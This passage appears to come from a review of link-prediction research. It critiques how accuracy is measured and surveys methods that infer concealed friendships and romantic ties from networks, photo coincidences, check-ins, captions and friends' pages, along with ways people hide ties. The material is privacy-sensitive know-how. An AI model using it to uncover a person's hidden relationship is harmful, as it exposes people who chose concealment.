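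The theorem does not fully explain the poor results. A friend could have the highest of Ana's scores and still account for a tiny share of the total. Common neighbours and Adamic/Adar do not use embeddings, and they did no better than HOP-Rec on BlogCatalog, so some of the difficulty must come from the network itself. The proof also covers only dot products. *How Low Can You Go?* (2025) examines how few dimensions a network needs when the embedding uses distances instead.

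### How standard tests make the task easier

*Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual test. Researchers remove a random sample of ties, draw an equal number of random unconnected pairs, and calculate how often a removed tie scores higher than an unconnected pair, which is the AUC. Drawing equal numbers inflates precision, as with the 94% in the table of ratios, but does not in itself bias AUC, which does not depend on the base rate.

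A more serious problem for AUC is that most random non-ties are easy to reject because the two people have no friends in common. Pairs who share friends but do not know each other are harder to reject, and a small random sample contains very few of them. Among the physicists, 214,616 unconnected pairs shared a co-author, but Yang and colleagues calculated that a balanced test would include only about 43 of these pairs.

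Testing on every non-tie does not solve this problem, because the easy pairs still outnumber the hard ones. When Yang and colleagues removed all the non-ties that shared a co-author, the AUC of two quite different methods changed by only 0.2%. PropFlow, which uses random walks through the network, had an AUC for all pairs together that was 36% higher than its best result at any single distance, so most of its apparent skill came from distinguishing near pairs from far ones.

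Researchers can also raise AUC by changing how they choose the non-ties in the test set. A link-prediction contest on the competition site Kaggle used a test set with roughly equal numbers of ties and non-ties at each distance. When Yang and colleagues sampled a Facebook network the same way, PropFlow's AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.99, although the method was the same. In real use, nobody could build such a test set without already knowing the ties.

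A program can also score well by guessing that popular people have ties, without learning anything about who knows whom. Someone with 100 friends appears in 100 ties, so a tie drawn at random is 100 times as likely to include that person as someone with a single friend. Popular people are not overrepresented in a random sample of non-ties. Aiyappa and colleagues tested 26 methods on 90 networks, not all of them social. Preferential attachment, which scores a pair only by multiplying their numbers of ties, had an average AUC of 0.83 and beat about half of the other methods. When the researchers sampled non-ties so that popular nodes appeared as often as they did among the ties, its AUC fell to 0.54, barely above chance, and it ranked last.

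*Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (Novák, Rečka and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop for links between 383 websites. A version of preferential attachment fell from 0.976 to 0.550 when each false link led to a site about as popular as the true link's destination. This network is an extreme case, because two groups of directory sites, 55 sites in all, produced about 95% of its links. Graph neural networks that also used the sites' text still reached about 0.90 on the harder test.

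Researchers also tend to train and test a program within one network. Horvát and colleagues argue that this makes the results too optimistic, because the training and test pairs may not be independent. They instead trained their classifier on the Facebook networks of four American universities and tested it on a fifth. It was almost as accurate as within a single network when the networks had similar structures. Caltech's network, the smallest, was hard to predict from any of the others. The results are encouraging for a platform that wants to apply a classifier to a new student population, but they provide little evidence about families or towns, because all five networks were of students. The task was also easier than searching all pairs of non-members, because the candidates were limited to pairs who shared a contact on the platform.

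Measured accuracy also depends on which ties are removed. *Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction* (Bi, Deng and colleagues, 2026) varied this in 45 networks, using eight prediction methods. All eight were much more accurate when the removed ties mostly joined well-connected nodes, which still have many other ties to predict from. The paper cites evidence that ties missing from real data more often join nodes with few connections. If so, removing ties at random makes the task look easier than it is.

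These criticisms have only partly changed practice. *Quantifying discriminability of evaluation metrics in link prediction for real networks* (2024) reports that AUC is still the most widely used measure. *Domain matters* (2025), itself a study of how to evaluate link prediction, draws one random non-tie for each test tie and does not examine the effect of that choice. Kalyani and colleagues drew ten non-ties for every tie and matched them by distance. They found that the best methods for pairs two steps apart were often not the best for pairs three steps apart. Ten to one is still an easy ratio, and the program in the example would be right 62% of the time at that ratio.

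Some newer papers use stricter evaluations. *Concorde* (2026) compares every test tie with every non-tie instead of a sample of them. *Hyperbolic Graph Embedders for Link Prediction and Topology Reconstruction* (2026) reports Menand and Seshadhri's per-person score, along with precision at the very top of the list.

### When a good ranking is enough

A list of flagged pairs can still be useful to someone who intends to check it, even if 93% of the pairs are wrong. Picking at random from all 10,000 pairs, they would need about 200 checks to find a tie, compared with about 13 among the 538 flagged pairs. Lü and colleagues describe such predictions as a guide for further experiments, and even *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* accepts that link prediction may be useful where false alarms far outnumber correct predictions.

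Checking can also greatly improve precision. Suppose a search of public pages confirms 90% of the real ties on the list and wrongly confirms 2% of the non-ties. It would leave 36 real ties and about ten false ones, so 78% of the confirmed pairs would be right. An AI agent could make it practical to run such searches on hundreds of pairs, though the result would depend on the agent's error rate. A flagged pair that the search did not confirm would have less than a 1% chance of a tie. But the calculation assumes most of the ties have left some public evidence. If ties like the one between Ines and Marek leave none, finding nothing about the couple is no evidence against a tie, and the chance stays at roughly 7%.

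*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defends AUC more generally. It proves that the rarity of one outcome is not a sufficient reason to prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, although many researchers, including Yang and colleagues, recommend that measure for such cases. Suppose a program ranks a non-tie just above a real tie, and an improvement to the program swaps them. AUC rises by the same amount wherever on the list this happens, but the precision-recall area rises more if it happens near the top. Which measure is better depends on how people will use the list. If nobody has decided that yet, there is no reason to value one correction above another.

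They also show that the precision-recall area can favour improvements for groups in which the outcome is common. In link prediction, a program could raise its score by getting better at predicting ties among very sociable students while staying poor at predicting them among people with few friends.

This is a good defence of AUC for comparing methods in general, but a weaker one for shortlists. An observer with time to check 500 pairs needs real ties among those 500, and the example with 500 false leads at the top shows that an AUC of 0.95 does not guarantee even one. A better measure for this purpose is recall among the pairs the observer has time to check. None of these measures gives the probability that Ines and Marek have a tie, because the observer still needs the base rate to work that out.

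### Questions to ask of a published accuracy figure

- **What does the figure measure?** "95% accurate" could refer to AUC, precision or the share of all pairs classified correctly. Only precision is the chance that a flagged pair is real.
- **How many non-ties were there for each tie?** If the test had equal numbers, work out the precision again using the ratio expected in real use.
- **How did the researchers choose the non-ties?** Random strangers are easy to reject. People with similar numbers of friends and some friends in common make a much harder test.
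- **Who set the cutoff?** Researchers often cut the list at the true number of ties, which an outside observer would not know.
- **Is the result for a whole network or for each person?** A program may do well overall by finding the ties of a few well-connected people.
- **Did the program train on the same network?** If so, ask whether the observer would have known ties from that network to train on.
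- **Which ties did the researchers hide?** A random sample of recorded friendships may be much easier to recover than the relationships that the observer is looking for.

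## Checking whether the methods find ties that people conceal

Most tests of whether a method can find missing ties delete recorded friendships but leave everything around them in place. Besides keeping their relationship off their profiles, Ines and Marek may have avoided adding each other's friends, stayed out of each other's photographs and joined different groups. Success at finding deleted friendships is therefore good evidence that a method can find concealed ones only if people who conceal a tie leave similar traces around it.

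### Why concealed ties are not missing at random

Data are missing completely at random if every entry has the same chance of being absent. They are missing not at random if an entry's chance of being absent depends on what it would have shown, even after allowing for everything else on record. A friendship missing because a web page failed to load is an example of the first kind, and a relationship missing because it is an affair is an example of the second.

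The difference can make a program look much better than it is. Suppose the program from the earlier example catches 80% of ties deleted at random but only 20% of concealed ones, because the couples hiding them share few visible friends. Among 10,000 pairs with 50 concealed ties, it would flag ten of those ties and, as before, about 498 pairs without ties. Only 2% of its flags would be right, instead of 7%. The researcher would still measure a catch rate of 80%, because the test included no concealed ties.

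Training can make concealed ties even harder to find. A classifier learns its weights from visible ties, so if visible couples share many friends, it treats a lack of shared friends as evidence against a tie. It can therefore miss couples who have kept their friends apart.

A test on random deletions can also understate how well a method finds concealed ties, because many people hide only the profile entry. If Ines and Marek leave their relationship off their profiles but keep eleven mutual friends, they may be easier to find than an average pair of Facebook friends, who are often just acquaintances. The test could therefore overstate or understate success, depending on how much else people change when they hide a tie.

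Studies of non-random gaps do not show whether the methods can find concealed ties. He and colleagues varied which part of each network the program was given, but the ties it had to recover were the same random 20% every time, so they measured how a biased view affects the search for ordinary ties. In the 74 social networks, programs did better when given all the ties within a sample of people than when given a sample of ties. In most kinds of network, programs did slightly worse when the visible part followed long chains of contacts, a pattern the researchers compare to some observations of criminal activity. A stacked model was the best method in 109 of the 120 combinations of network type and pattern, so one good method can work well with many kinds of gap. But none of the 20 patterns involved people choosing which of their own ties to withhold.

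Zhou, Michalak and colleagues point out in *Attacking Similarity-Based Link Prediction in Social Networks* (2018) that the usual scores assume the observer has measured the visible network correctly. People who want to hide a tie have a reason to make those measurements wrong.

### Ties between people who never joined

Horvát and colleagues tested a more realistic case, in which the program had no data on any ties within a whole group of people. They treated each of their five university Facebook networks as the complete set of friendships in a community, and divided the students into members and non-members of an imaginary platform. Each member had a fixed probability of uploading an address book that listed contacts outside the platform. The task was to predict which non-members knew each other.

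Nobody knows exactly how people join a platform, so Horvát and colleagues simulated it in five ways. In one extreme case, people joined independently of each other, and in another, membership spread from one person to all of that person's friends, then to all of theirs. Predictions were usually worst when membership spread this way, but otherwise the choice of simulation made little difference. Accuracy generally rose with the share of people who were members and the share of members who uploaded their contacts.

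For each pair of non-members who shared a contact, the program recorded the number of shared contacts, how many of those contacts knew each other, the number of three-step chains between the pair, and several similar measures. A random forest tested on a university it had not trained on had an AUC of at least 0.85, even with cautious assumptions about membership and uploading. It used no names, ages, locations or messages, which a real platform would usually have.

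This is good evidence that staying off a platform does not hide someone's friendships from its operator. The operator can infer them from other people's address books, which a non-member does not control. But the non-members in the study were not trying to hide anything. They were ordinary Facebook users whom the researchers had relabelled as non-members, and they had as many ties to members as anyone else.

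Real non-members might differ. Horvát and colleagues cite two surveys of students in which members and non-members differed in age, ethnicity and gender but not in social trust or concern about privacy. Neither survey directly measured how sociable the two groups were. People who stay away to protect a particular relationship may also be atypical, even if non-members are typical on average.

### Tests on ties labelled as hidden or sensitive

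Some researchers explicitly present link prediction as an attack on privacy. In *Links reconstruction attack*, Fire, Katz and colleagues (2013) describe a method for detecting connections that a user wanted to hide. They trained classifiers on small communities, including Facebook users at one company, researchers on the site Academia.edu, students who worked together on homework and adults who exchanged text messages. The paper is a chapter of *Security and Privacy in Social Networks*, edited by Altshuler, Elovici and colleagues.

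The classifiers learned from recorded ties in each community, so nobody had hidden these ties either. For non-ties, the researchers used either random pairs (the "easy" set) or pairs two steps apart (the "hard" set). They report high accuracy at telling recorded ties from these non-ties, which is a different problem from the one the method is named for.

They also conclude that hiding your own links is ineffective unless other people in the network do the same. This is convincing however accurate the classifier is, because a friendship normally appears on two lists. If Ines hides her friend list, an observer can still rebuild much of it by finding her on her friends' lists. If Marek has hidden his list too, the rebuilt list won't include him, but it will include many of the friends they share, which is the evidence a scoring program needs.

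Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks*, define sensitive links better than earlier work did, as ties that exist but that users intentionally conceal, such as private friendships and confidential transactions. But, much as in earlier tests, they arbitrarily removed 10% of the visible links and labelled those sensitive. Three of the six networks consist of citations between documents, so they contain no relationships that people could have been concealing.

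Wu and colleagues argue that attackers can easily infer hidden links because the people they connect remain close in the network. Among Asian users of the music service LastFM, pairs whose link had been removed were on average 2.5 steps apart, compared with 5.6 steps for pairs who had never been linked. But we would expect this difference after random removal, and it doesn't measure how far apart people are when they have chosen to hide a tie.

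The work is mainly about defence. The algorithm simulates an attacker, then adds and removes links until the attacker can no longer pick out the sensitive ones. On Cora, one of the citation networks, it reduced the AUC of most of the eight attacks to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A program trained on the altered network could still predict other missing links with an AUC of about 0.81.

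Wu and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every possible attack. The probability that an attacker's inferred set of sensitive links differs from the true set is at least

(H − I − 1) ÷ log N

where H is the uncertainty about the sensitive links before publication, I is the amount by which the published network reduces that uncertainty, and N is the number of sets that the sensitive links could form. The algorithm works by lowering I, which raises the minimum chance of error. This is a weaker guarantee than it might seem, because an attacker who identifies 99 of 100 sensitive links and misses one has still got the set wrong. The defence is also available only to whoever publishes the data, who must know which links are sensitive in order to protect them.

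### Finding a partner among declared friends

People often conceal romantic relationships, though everyone in Backstrom and Kleinberg's main sample had declared theirs. To calculate dispersion, the program examines every pair of friends that a user and a candidate have in common. A pair adds 1 to the score only if the two are not friends with each other and share no friends in the user's network except the user and the candidate.

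Suppose Ines has Tomas on her friend list and shares four friends with him. Two are colleagues who know each other, one is a cousin and one is an old classmate. Four people make six pairs. The pair of colleagues adds 0, and each of the other five pairs adds 1 if the two people are connected only through Ines and Tomas, so the dispersion is 5. Ines also shares ten friends with Petra, all from one office where everybody knows everybody. Petra's dispersion is 0, although a count of mutual friends would rank her well above Tomas.

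Dividing dispersion by the number of mutual friends raised the share of users whose highest-scoring friend was their partner to 48.0%. The best version, recursive dispersion, repeats the calculation and gives more weight to mutual friends who have high scores. The table gives the percentage of users whose partner came first under different measures.

| Measure | All | Married | In a relationship |
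|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual friends | 24.7 | 32.1 | 13.2 |
| Recursive dispersion | 50.6 | 60.7 | 34.4 |
| Photos together | 41.5 | 44.9 | 34.7 |
| How often the user viewed the friend's profile | 30.1 | 21.0 | 44.1 |

A classifier that combined 120 measures of network structure and activity was right 70.5% of the time. Much of that activity, such as messages and profile views, is visible only to the platform.

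Dispersion worked better for older relationships. It takes time for a partner to meet someone's family, colleagues and old friends, and to add them on Facebook. For unmarried couples who had reported their relationship less than a year before, profile views worked better. This suggests that dispersion would do badly on many secret relationships, since the partners may never introduce each other to anyone. The study included no secret relationships, so its data cannot confirm this.

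Backstrom and Kleinberg's results also suggest that the network alone is a poor guide to whether people who declare nothing have a partner. The researchers took about 129,000 users, some single and some not, and tried to predict which were in a relationship. Always guessing that a user had a partner was right 59.8% of the time. Using the network raised this only to 61.6%, whereas age, gender, country and time on the site gave 67.9%. The network helped more in telling single people from married ones, with 66.1% accuracy against a baseline of 56.6%, but the personal details alone reached 78.0%.

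Single people also have friends who know several parts of their lives, such as a brother or sister. Some friend always has the highest dispersion, so the program can return a result even when the user has no partner. Dispersion can therefore help identify what kind of relationship a visible tie is, but it is poor evidence that a partner exists.

### Criminal and terrorist networks

People planning a crime have unusually strong reasons to conceal their ties, so data about them might provide the test that is missing elsewhere. In *Link Prediction in Highly Fractional Data Sets*, Fire, Puzis and Elovici used Profiles in Terror, a network of 244 people and 840 relationships that researchers had compiled from public sources. They removed ties from this and five other networks in steps of 5%, up to 95%. The table gives the AUC with different shares of the ties still visible.

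| Network | People | 100% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles in Terror | 244 | 0.985 | 0.966 | 0.940 | 0.789 |
| Facebook co-workers | 165 | 0.893 | 0.820 | 0.791 | 0.738 |
| University researchers | 207 | 0.952 | 0.920 | 0.895 | 0.799 |
| Text messages | 103 | 0.941 | 0.908 | 0.877 | 0.744 |
| Students' homework | 185 | 0.926 | 0.841 | 0.762 | 0.629 |
| AnyBeat, a social network | 12,645 | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.966 | 0.954 |

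The test that produced an AUC of 0.940 with more than half the ties gone was easy in several ways. The researchers removed ties at random and used equal numbers of ties and random non-ties, although the full terrorist network has about 34 unconnected pairs for every tie. The examples of real ties came from the complete network, so some were still visible, and the classifier could learn from others that the researchers had removed. Someone investigating a real group would have no such labels for its hidden ties.

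Fire, Puzis and Elovici suggest that ties in the terrorist network were easy to recover because it contains large cliques, groups in which everyone is tied to everyone else. If a record links ten people who attended the same meeting, and one of the 45 ties is deleted, the two people it joined still have eight contacts in common. A conspirator who met only one of the others, in private, would leave no such pattern. They cite a study of the group behind the 2004 Madrid train bombing, whose network consisted mainly of weak ties that were hard to detect.

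The AnyBeat result has a different explanation. The classifier's AUC was still above 0.9 with only 5% of ties visible, but the number of shared friends was then almost uninformative. The most informative feature was the two people's total number of friends, so the classifier probably succeeded largely by predicting ties for popular people, as preferential attachment does.

Other work on covert networks uses similar methods. *Matching-centrality decomposition and the forecasting of new links in networks* (2013) tests its model on a terrorist network after deleting between 2% and 98% of the ties, again at random. In *Structural Analysis of Criminal Network and Predicting Hidden Links using Machine Learning* (2015), the AUC of the prediction model fell as the researchers removed more ties from a criminal network, but the AUC for finding hidden links rose, although they had expected it to fall.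 Removing more ties also changes which pairs count as hidden, so the scores come from different tests and the rise doesn't show that missing evidence helps.

A more serious problem is that the ground truth is incomplete. A terrorist network compiled from public sources contains only the ties that police, courts or journalists discovered. If a program correctly predicted a tie that stayed secret, the test would count it as a false alarm. Fire, Puzis and Elovici acknowledge that their original networks may have gaps but disregard them. The success rate for undiscovered ties remains unknown and could be quite different from the rate for discovered ones.

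A better test would use a record that does not depend on what people disclose or what investigators find. *Effectiveness of Link Prediction for Face-to-Face Behavioral Networks* (Tsugawa and Ohsaki, 2013) used data from 110 conference attendees whose badges detected when two of them stood face to face within about a metre and a half. When applied to contacts from the first 30 hours, the resource-allocation score predicted new contacts in the next 30 hours with 30% to 45% precision and 10% to 20% recall. These were future ties rather than concealed ones, and people wearing tracking badges have little chance to meet in secret. But badges can record a meeting that neither person has mentioned online, so similar data could show whether a program finds ties that are absent from friend lists.

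### Hiding a tie on purpose

Waniek and colleagues modeled the problem from the point of view of a person who has several undeclared ties and can make a limited number of changes to her visible friendships. An observer then ranks all the unconnected pairs, and she wants her undeclared ties to rank as low as possible.

The effect of changing a friend list depends on which friend the change involves. Ana has 4 visible friends, Ben has 3, and they share 2, so their Jaccard score is 0.4. The table shows how the score would change if Ana edited her list.

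| Change to Ana's list | Shared friends | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40 |
| Remove a friend she shares with Ben | 1 | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20 |
| Remove a friend Ben does not have | 2 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 |
| Add a friend Ben does not have | 2 | 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 |
| Add a friend of Ben's | 3 | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 |

If Ana removes friends without considering whether they know Ben, she may make her tie to him more conspicuous. Removing a friend Ben does not have would leave the number of neighbours she and Ben share unchanged, but it might lower the scores of some other pairs, which would move Ana and Ben up the ranking. In simulations by Waniek and colleagues, random changes in many cases left the undeclared ties more exposed than before.

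They prove that finding the best set of changes is NP-complete for nine common scores, including common neighbours, Jaccard and Adamic/Adar, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. Zhou and colleagues' proof for a related problem shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose everyone in a group knows Greta, some pairs in the group have secret ties, and these pairs share no other friends. When one person drops Greta, she stops being a shared friend for all of that person's secret ties. To hide every secret tie with the fewest changes, the group must find the smallest set of people that includes at least one member of each secret pair. This is the vertex-cover problem, a standard problem with no known fast solution.

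Waniek and colleagues go too far in concluding that any attempt to find the best way to hide is futile. Zhou and colleagues show that, if the only changes allowed are deletions, one fast method can hide a single tie from scores based on shared friends, and another can hide all the ties among a group's members. Finding the best way to hide even one tie is hard if the observer uses the Katz score, because every chain of friends between the two people contributes to it. Even then, a good solution may be enough to protect a relationship.

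Waniek and colleagues therefore tested two simple strategies. One removes contacts that the person shares with her hidden friends, starting with whoever is connected to the most of them. The other adds new friends, so that other pairs rank above the hidden ones. The largest test used 829,725 phone calls among 248,763 customers of a European telephone company. The researchers chose ten people with at least nine contacts each and, for each person, five random sets of three ties to hide. Each person could make five changes.

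Removing shared contacts lowered the observer's success much more than adding new ones, which had almost no effect. Dividing the five changes between the two strategies gave no extra benefit. In smaller networks, adding contacts did help, but removing them was still better. Simulations also indicated that ties are harder to hide in large networks and in sparse ones, where people have few contacts on average.

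This is the most direct evidence that a person can weaken a program's predictions, and doing so takes far less than leaving the network. But it comes from a simulation in which the researchers picked ordinary phone contacts at random, not ties that people had really concealed. Five changes may also weaken the prediction much less for a couple with many mutual friends. If Ines removed five of the eleven friends she shares with Marek, they would still have six in common.

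The strategy also requires her to know who Marek's friends are, which Waniek and colleagues accept is not always the case, especially if only one of the two is trying to hide the tie. She also has to remove five visible friendships. The strategy fails against an observer who has kept an earlier copy of the network, because that copy still includes the friends she removed. In that case she has to avoid creating the record at all, for example by not making a phone call.

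Even a successful change affects only scores calculated from visible friendships. For example, removing a mutual friend from Ines's list does not change the caption in the cousin's wedding album.

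## Adding evidence from places, photographs and text

Researchers were inferring ties from where people took photographs, what they wrote under them and what their friends posted years before language models could search the web. These studies are closer to what AI agents do than classic link prediction is, because several of the methods work without a friend list.

### Repeated coincidences

Suppose Ines and Marek each upload photographs to Flickr. Neither appears in the other's pictures, but both photographed Lisbon on the same day in March, Kraków on the same day in June and Bergen on the same day in August. One coincidence would be weak evidence that they know each other, since thousands of people photograph Lisbon every day, but three are harder to attribute to chance.

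In 2010 David Crandall and colleagues measured how quickly repeated coincidences in time and place become evidence of friendship. Knight reports in *Online photo coincidences betray your friends* that the team took 38 million Flickr photographs with recorded times and locations and divided the world into cells about 80 kilometres across. They then looked for pairs of users who had photographed the same cell on the same day, and checked whether the two were contacts on the site.

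| Coincidences | Chance that the two are contacts | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.0134% | 1 to 7,500 |
| Three | 5% | 1 to 19 |
| Five | Nearly 60% | About 3 to 2 |

By Bayes' rule, each coincidence in these figures multiplied the odds of friendship by between five and seven. Crandall's team explained the steep rise with a simple model of 7,500 people who each have one friend and visit one of 100 places every day. Two friends go somewhere together on one day in twenty and otherwise choose at random. Strangers are therefore in the same place on 1% of days and friends on about 6%, so each coincidence multiplies the odds by about six. Leaving aside the days the two spend apart, five coincidences multiply the odds by more than 7,000, which raises a 1 in 7,500 chance to about 50%.

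The multiplication works only if the coincidences are independent. Two strangers who follow the same football team to five away matches will coincide five times for a single reason. Crandall mentioned a similar problem with concerts, where thousands of strangers take photographs at once. People may also take more photographs when they are with friends, which would make coincidences look more informative than they are. But many Flickr users hide their contacts or never list any, so some of the pairs counted as strangers probably knew each other.

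The 60% is also a precision figure for pairs with five coincidences, and it doesn't measure how many friends reach five. The researchers counted each cell only once per pair, so a couple who spend every evening together in one city would have a single coincidence.

### Comparing the places people go

Within a city, an observer can use much smaller places, such as a particular café, but many friends have no such place in common. In *walk2friends*, Backes, Pang and colleagues (2017) collected a year of Instagram check-ins from New York, Los Angeles and London, and found that about 30% of pairs of friends had never checked in at the same place. Half of the 14 earlier measures they tested could not score such pairs. Their own method builds a profile of each person's movements and compares the profiles.

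The program links every user to the places they have visited, with more weight on frequent visits. It then takes random walks through this network, stepping from a person to a place, from the place to someone else who goes there, and so on. A walk from Ines might pass through her climbing gym to Tomas, who also climbs there, and on to his bakery. If Marek uses the same bakery, random walks from him will pass through some of the same people and places, although he has never been to the gym. A small neural network then gives each user a list of 128 numbers, chosen so that people with similar surroundings in these walks get similar lists. The score for a pair is the similarity of their two lists. These lists are embeddings, like those that other researchers build from friendships, but the program builds them without any friendship data.

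For users with at least 20 check-ins, the AUC was about 0.8, which was 13% to 20% higher than that of the best earlier measure. It was still about 0.7 for pairs with no place in common, where the best earlier measures did little better than guessing. In Los Angeles it was near 0.75 even when the researchers included people with as few as five check-ins.

These results come from tests with equal numbers of friends and strangers. At a cutoff that Backes and colleagues consider good, the program flagged as friends 80% of the pairs who were friends in Los Angeles and 34% of the pairs who were strangers. The 30,679 users there form about 471 million pairs, of which 129,004 are friends. Applied to all these pairs, the program would flag about 103,000 pairs of friends and 160 million pairs of strangers. It could help an observer rank candidates they already had other reasons to suspect, but it could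 hardly find a hidden tie by itself.

### Strangers with the same routine

Many strangers look like friends because they share places for unrelated reasons. They may work for different companies in one building, or have children at the same school. Chen, Kelty and colleagues (2022), in *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility*, call such people non-social co-locators. In three sets of check-ins and one set of phone records, they looked for people who were at the same place within the same hour but had no recorded tie.

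They then estimated how often an ideal program could predict a person's next location from other people's past movements alone. On Weeplaces, a site that mapped users' check-ins, the typical figure was 17% using the friend who most often shared the person's locations, and 12% using the stranger who most often did. Using the top three strangers together raised the stranger figure to 20%. In the other datasets, it took about two to eight strangers to match the top friend.

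Chen and colleagues predicted movements, not friendships. But if a few strangers' movements resemble Ines's closely enough to predict where she will go, a similar resemblance between her movements and Marek's is weak evidence that they know each other. Strangers who visited the same places up to twelve hours apart were almost as informative as those who were there at the same time, even though people on such different schedules might never meet.

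An individual friend was still more informative than an individual stranger, so shared places are some evidence of a tie. A few of the strangers may actually be friends, since the sites record only part of anyone's social circle. If Ines and Marek had never listed each other, the study would have classified them as strangers who happened to be in the same places.

Shared routines affect Crandall's coincidences less, because a shared office or school produces only one coincidence however often people go there. They probably affect the profiles in *walk2friends* more, because those profiles cover everyday life in a single city, where neighbours and colleagues visit many of the same places.

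### Combining captions, hashtags, images, places and friendships

A check-in is usually part of a post that also contains a photograph and text. In *Everything About You*, Rahman and Backes (2020) tested how much each part reveals about friendships, using about 23 million public Instagram posts from Los Angeles and New York. They counted two people as friends if they openly followed each other. For each kind of evidence, they trained a random forest on pairs of friends and an equal number of random pairs of strangers.

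For captions, the program compared the words that two people used and gave more weight to rare ones. For hashtags, it kept only those used by two to ten people, which might include the name of a running group. It then compared pairs of people using several scores modelled on Adamic/Adar, with shared hashtags in place of shared friends.

An image-recognition program sorted the photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and the classifier compared how often two people posted each kind. Rahman and Backes did not try to recognise faces, because they assumed that people hiding a friendship would avoid posting pictures of themselves together. They used *walk2friends* for places, and for friendships they used an embedding of a network in which 80% of the friend pairs were visible. The combined score averaged the five resulting probabilities, giving more weight to the kinds of evidence that had worked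 better in training.

| Evidence used | AUC, Los Angeles | AUC, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Hashtags only | 0.855 | 0.866 |
| Captions only | 0.836 | 0.853 |
| Places only | 0.766 | 0.765 |
| Visible friendships only | 0.751 | 0.780 |
| Photographed scenes only | 0.594 | 0.637 |
| All five | 0.925 | 0.905 |
| All except friendships | 0.903 | 0.877 |
| All except places | 0.854 | 0.877 |
| All except captions | 0.908 | 0.852 |
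| All except hashtags | 0.927 | 0.902 |
| All except photographed scenes | 0.927 | 0.905 |

Removing every visible friendship lowered the AUC by only about 0.02 to 0.03. This is worrying for someone who hides their friend list, because their posts were nearly as revealing without it. The largest loss came from removing places in Los Angeles and from removing captions in New York, but the AUC stayed above 0.85 in both cases.

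The results for single sources are harder to compare because they cover different pairs of people. Only about 31% of the friend pairs had usable hashtags, whereas all had places. This difference in coverage probably explains why hashtags and captions together did worse in both cities than either did alone. Photographed scenes added almost nothing to the full combination, although in Los Angeles adding them to places alone raised the AUC from 0.766 to 0.825.

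Rahman and Backes also deleted up to half of everyone's posts from their data, and predictions that combined hashtags, captions and scenes became only slightly less accurate. Posting less would therefore give little protection by itself. But Rahman and Backes chose the deleted posts at random, while someone hiding a relationship would start with the posts most likely to reveal it.

The paper aims to detect pairs who explicitly hide their friendship, but acknowledges that nobody could obtain the true answers for such pairs. All the friends in its tests followed each other openly, so they had no reason to avoid using the same hashtags or checking in at the same places. The tests also used equal numbers of friend and stranger pairs, but only about one in 3,000 pairs of the Los Angeles users are friends, so precision would be far lower in real use.

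The caption program also discarded any word that more than 100 people had used, which in a city with 10,000 users almost certainly removed "sister" and "boyfriend". Even if a caption stated a relationship outright, the program would have used only its unusual words.

Photographs can reveal much more when a program recognises the people in them. In *Portrait of a Privacy Invasion*, Shoshitaishvili, Kruegel and Vigna (2015) combined face recognition with an analysis of where people appear in pictures to work out which of them were dating. Even if Ines and Marek posted no pictures of themselves together, they could still appear side by side in somebody else's.

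### What other people's pages reveal

An observer can sometimes find a hidden tie without inferring it, because a friend has published it. In *unFriendly*, Thomas, Grier and Nicol measured how often this happened among 83,000 Facebook profiles in two regions, when 56% of profiles in one region and 65% in the other were private. They searched the public profiles for friend lists that included private users and for messages that private users had written on other people's pages.

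They found about 1.6 million friendships involving private users. The average private user had 42 exposed friendships in one region and 23 in the other. Nearly 700,000 messages involving private users were also exposed. The true numbers were probably higher, since the data covered only about 35% of each user's friends. The friendships were recorded where anyone could read them, so identifying them required no score or cutoff, and false alarms were not a serious problem.

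The exposure occurred because Facebook let only the owner of a page decide who could see it. If Ines wrote on a friend's page, the friend's settings applied to her message. If the friend posted that she was at a bar with Ines, Ines had no control over who read it. The more people a post or photograph includes, the more likely at least one of them would have wanted a smaller audience. Thomas and colleagues built prototypes of a friend list and a message page that would show an item only to people accepted by everyone it mentioned. Under this rule, one cautious person could hide a group photograph from nearly everybody.

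The exposed friendships would not include Ines and Marek's, because neither lists the other. Their friends' writing could still reveal the relationship, but only if a friend mentions it or mentions the two together. Thomas and colleagues also tried to predict traits, including relationship status, from the exposed material. For users with more than 50 exposed items, predictions of relationship status based on friends' profiles were right 46% of the time, compared with 39% for always guessing the most common status. This is consistent with Backstrom and Kleinberg's finding that friendships are a poor guide to whether someone has a partner.

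### Which friends are closest

An observer who has a list of someone's friends still has to tell close friends from acquaintances. In *Inferring Tie Strength from Online Directed Behavior*, Jones, Settle and colleagues (2013) asked Facebook users to name their closest friends in real life, and matched 789 of these users to the first friend they named. They compared each of these friends with another, randomly chosen Facebook friend of the same user. The table shows the average number of times the user took each action towards the friend over six months.

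| Action | Closest friend | Other friend |
|---|---|---|
| Commented on something the friend posted | 37.5 | 2.0 |
| Sent a private message | 27.4 | 0.6 |
| "Liked" something of the friend's | 22.3 | 1.8 |
| Tagged the friend in a photograph | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| Wrote on the friend's page | 7.0 | 0.3 |

A logistic regression using these and other features had an AUC of 0.92, while simply adding up the interactions gave 0.90. Similarity was much less useful. For example, 33% of the closest friends had attended the same school as the user, but so had 28% of the others.

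Only the two people involved and the platform can see private messages, so a stranger cannot count them. But posts on the friend's page predicted closeness about as well, with an AUC of 0.82 compared with 0.81 for messages alone. Jones and colleagues suggest that close friends use every channel more, so an observer who sees only one channel still gets a good idea of how close two people are. This would give an outsider only limited help, because a post on someone's page was visible to the friends of both people, and a stranger could read it only if the owner had made the page public.

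People who hide a relationship are also the most likely to break this pattern. They may, for example, exchange private messages every night but never comment on each other's photographs.

Even with all the platform's data, picking out the closest friend is difficult. The program identified 74% of the closest friends and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. For someone with 200 friends, it would wrongly flag about 12 people. Some of those 12 might also be close friends, since the comparison group contained everyone except the first person named. The "closest friend" could also be a relative or a partner, so a high score does not show what kind of tie it is. The method ranked only visible ties, since every candidate was already a Facebook friend of the user.

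### What these methods share with link prediction

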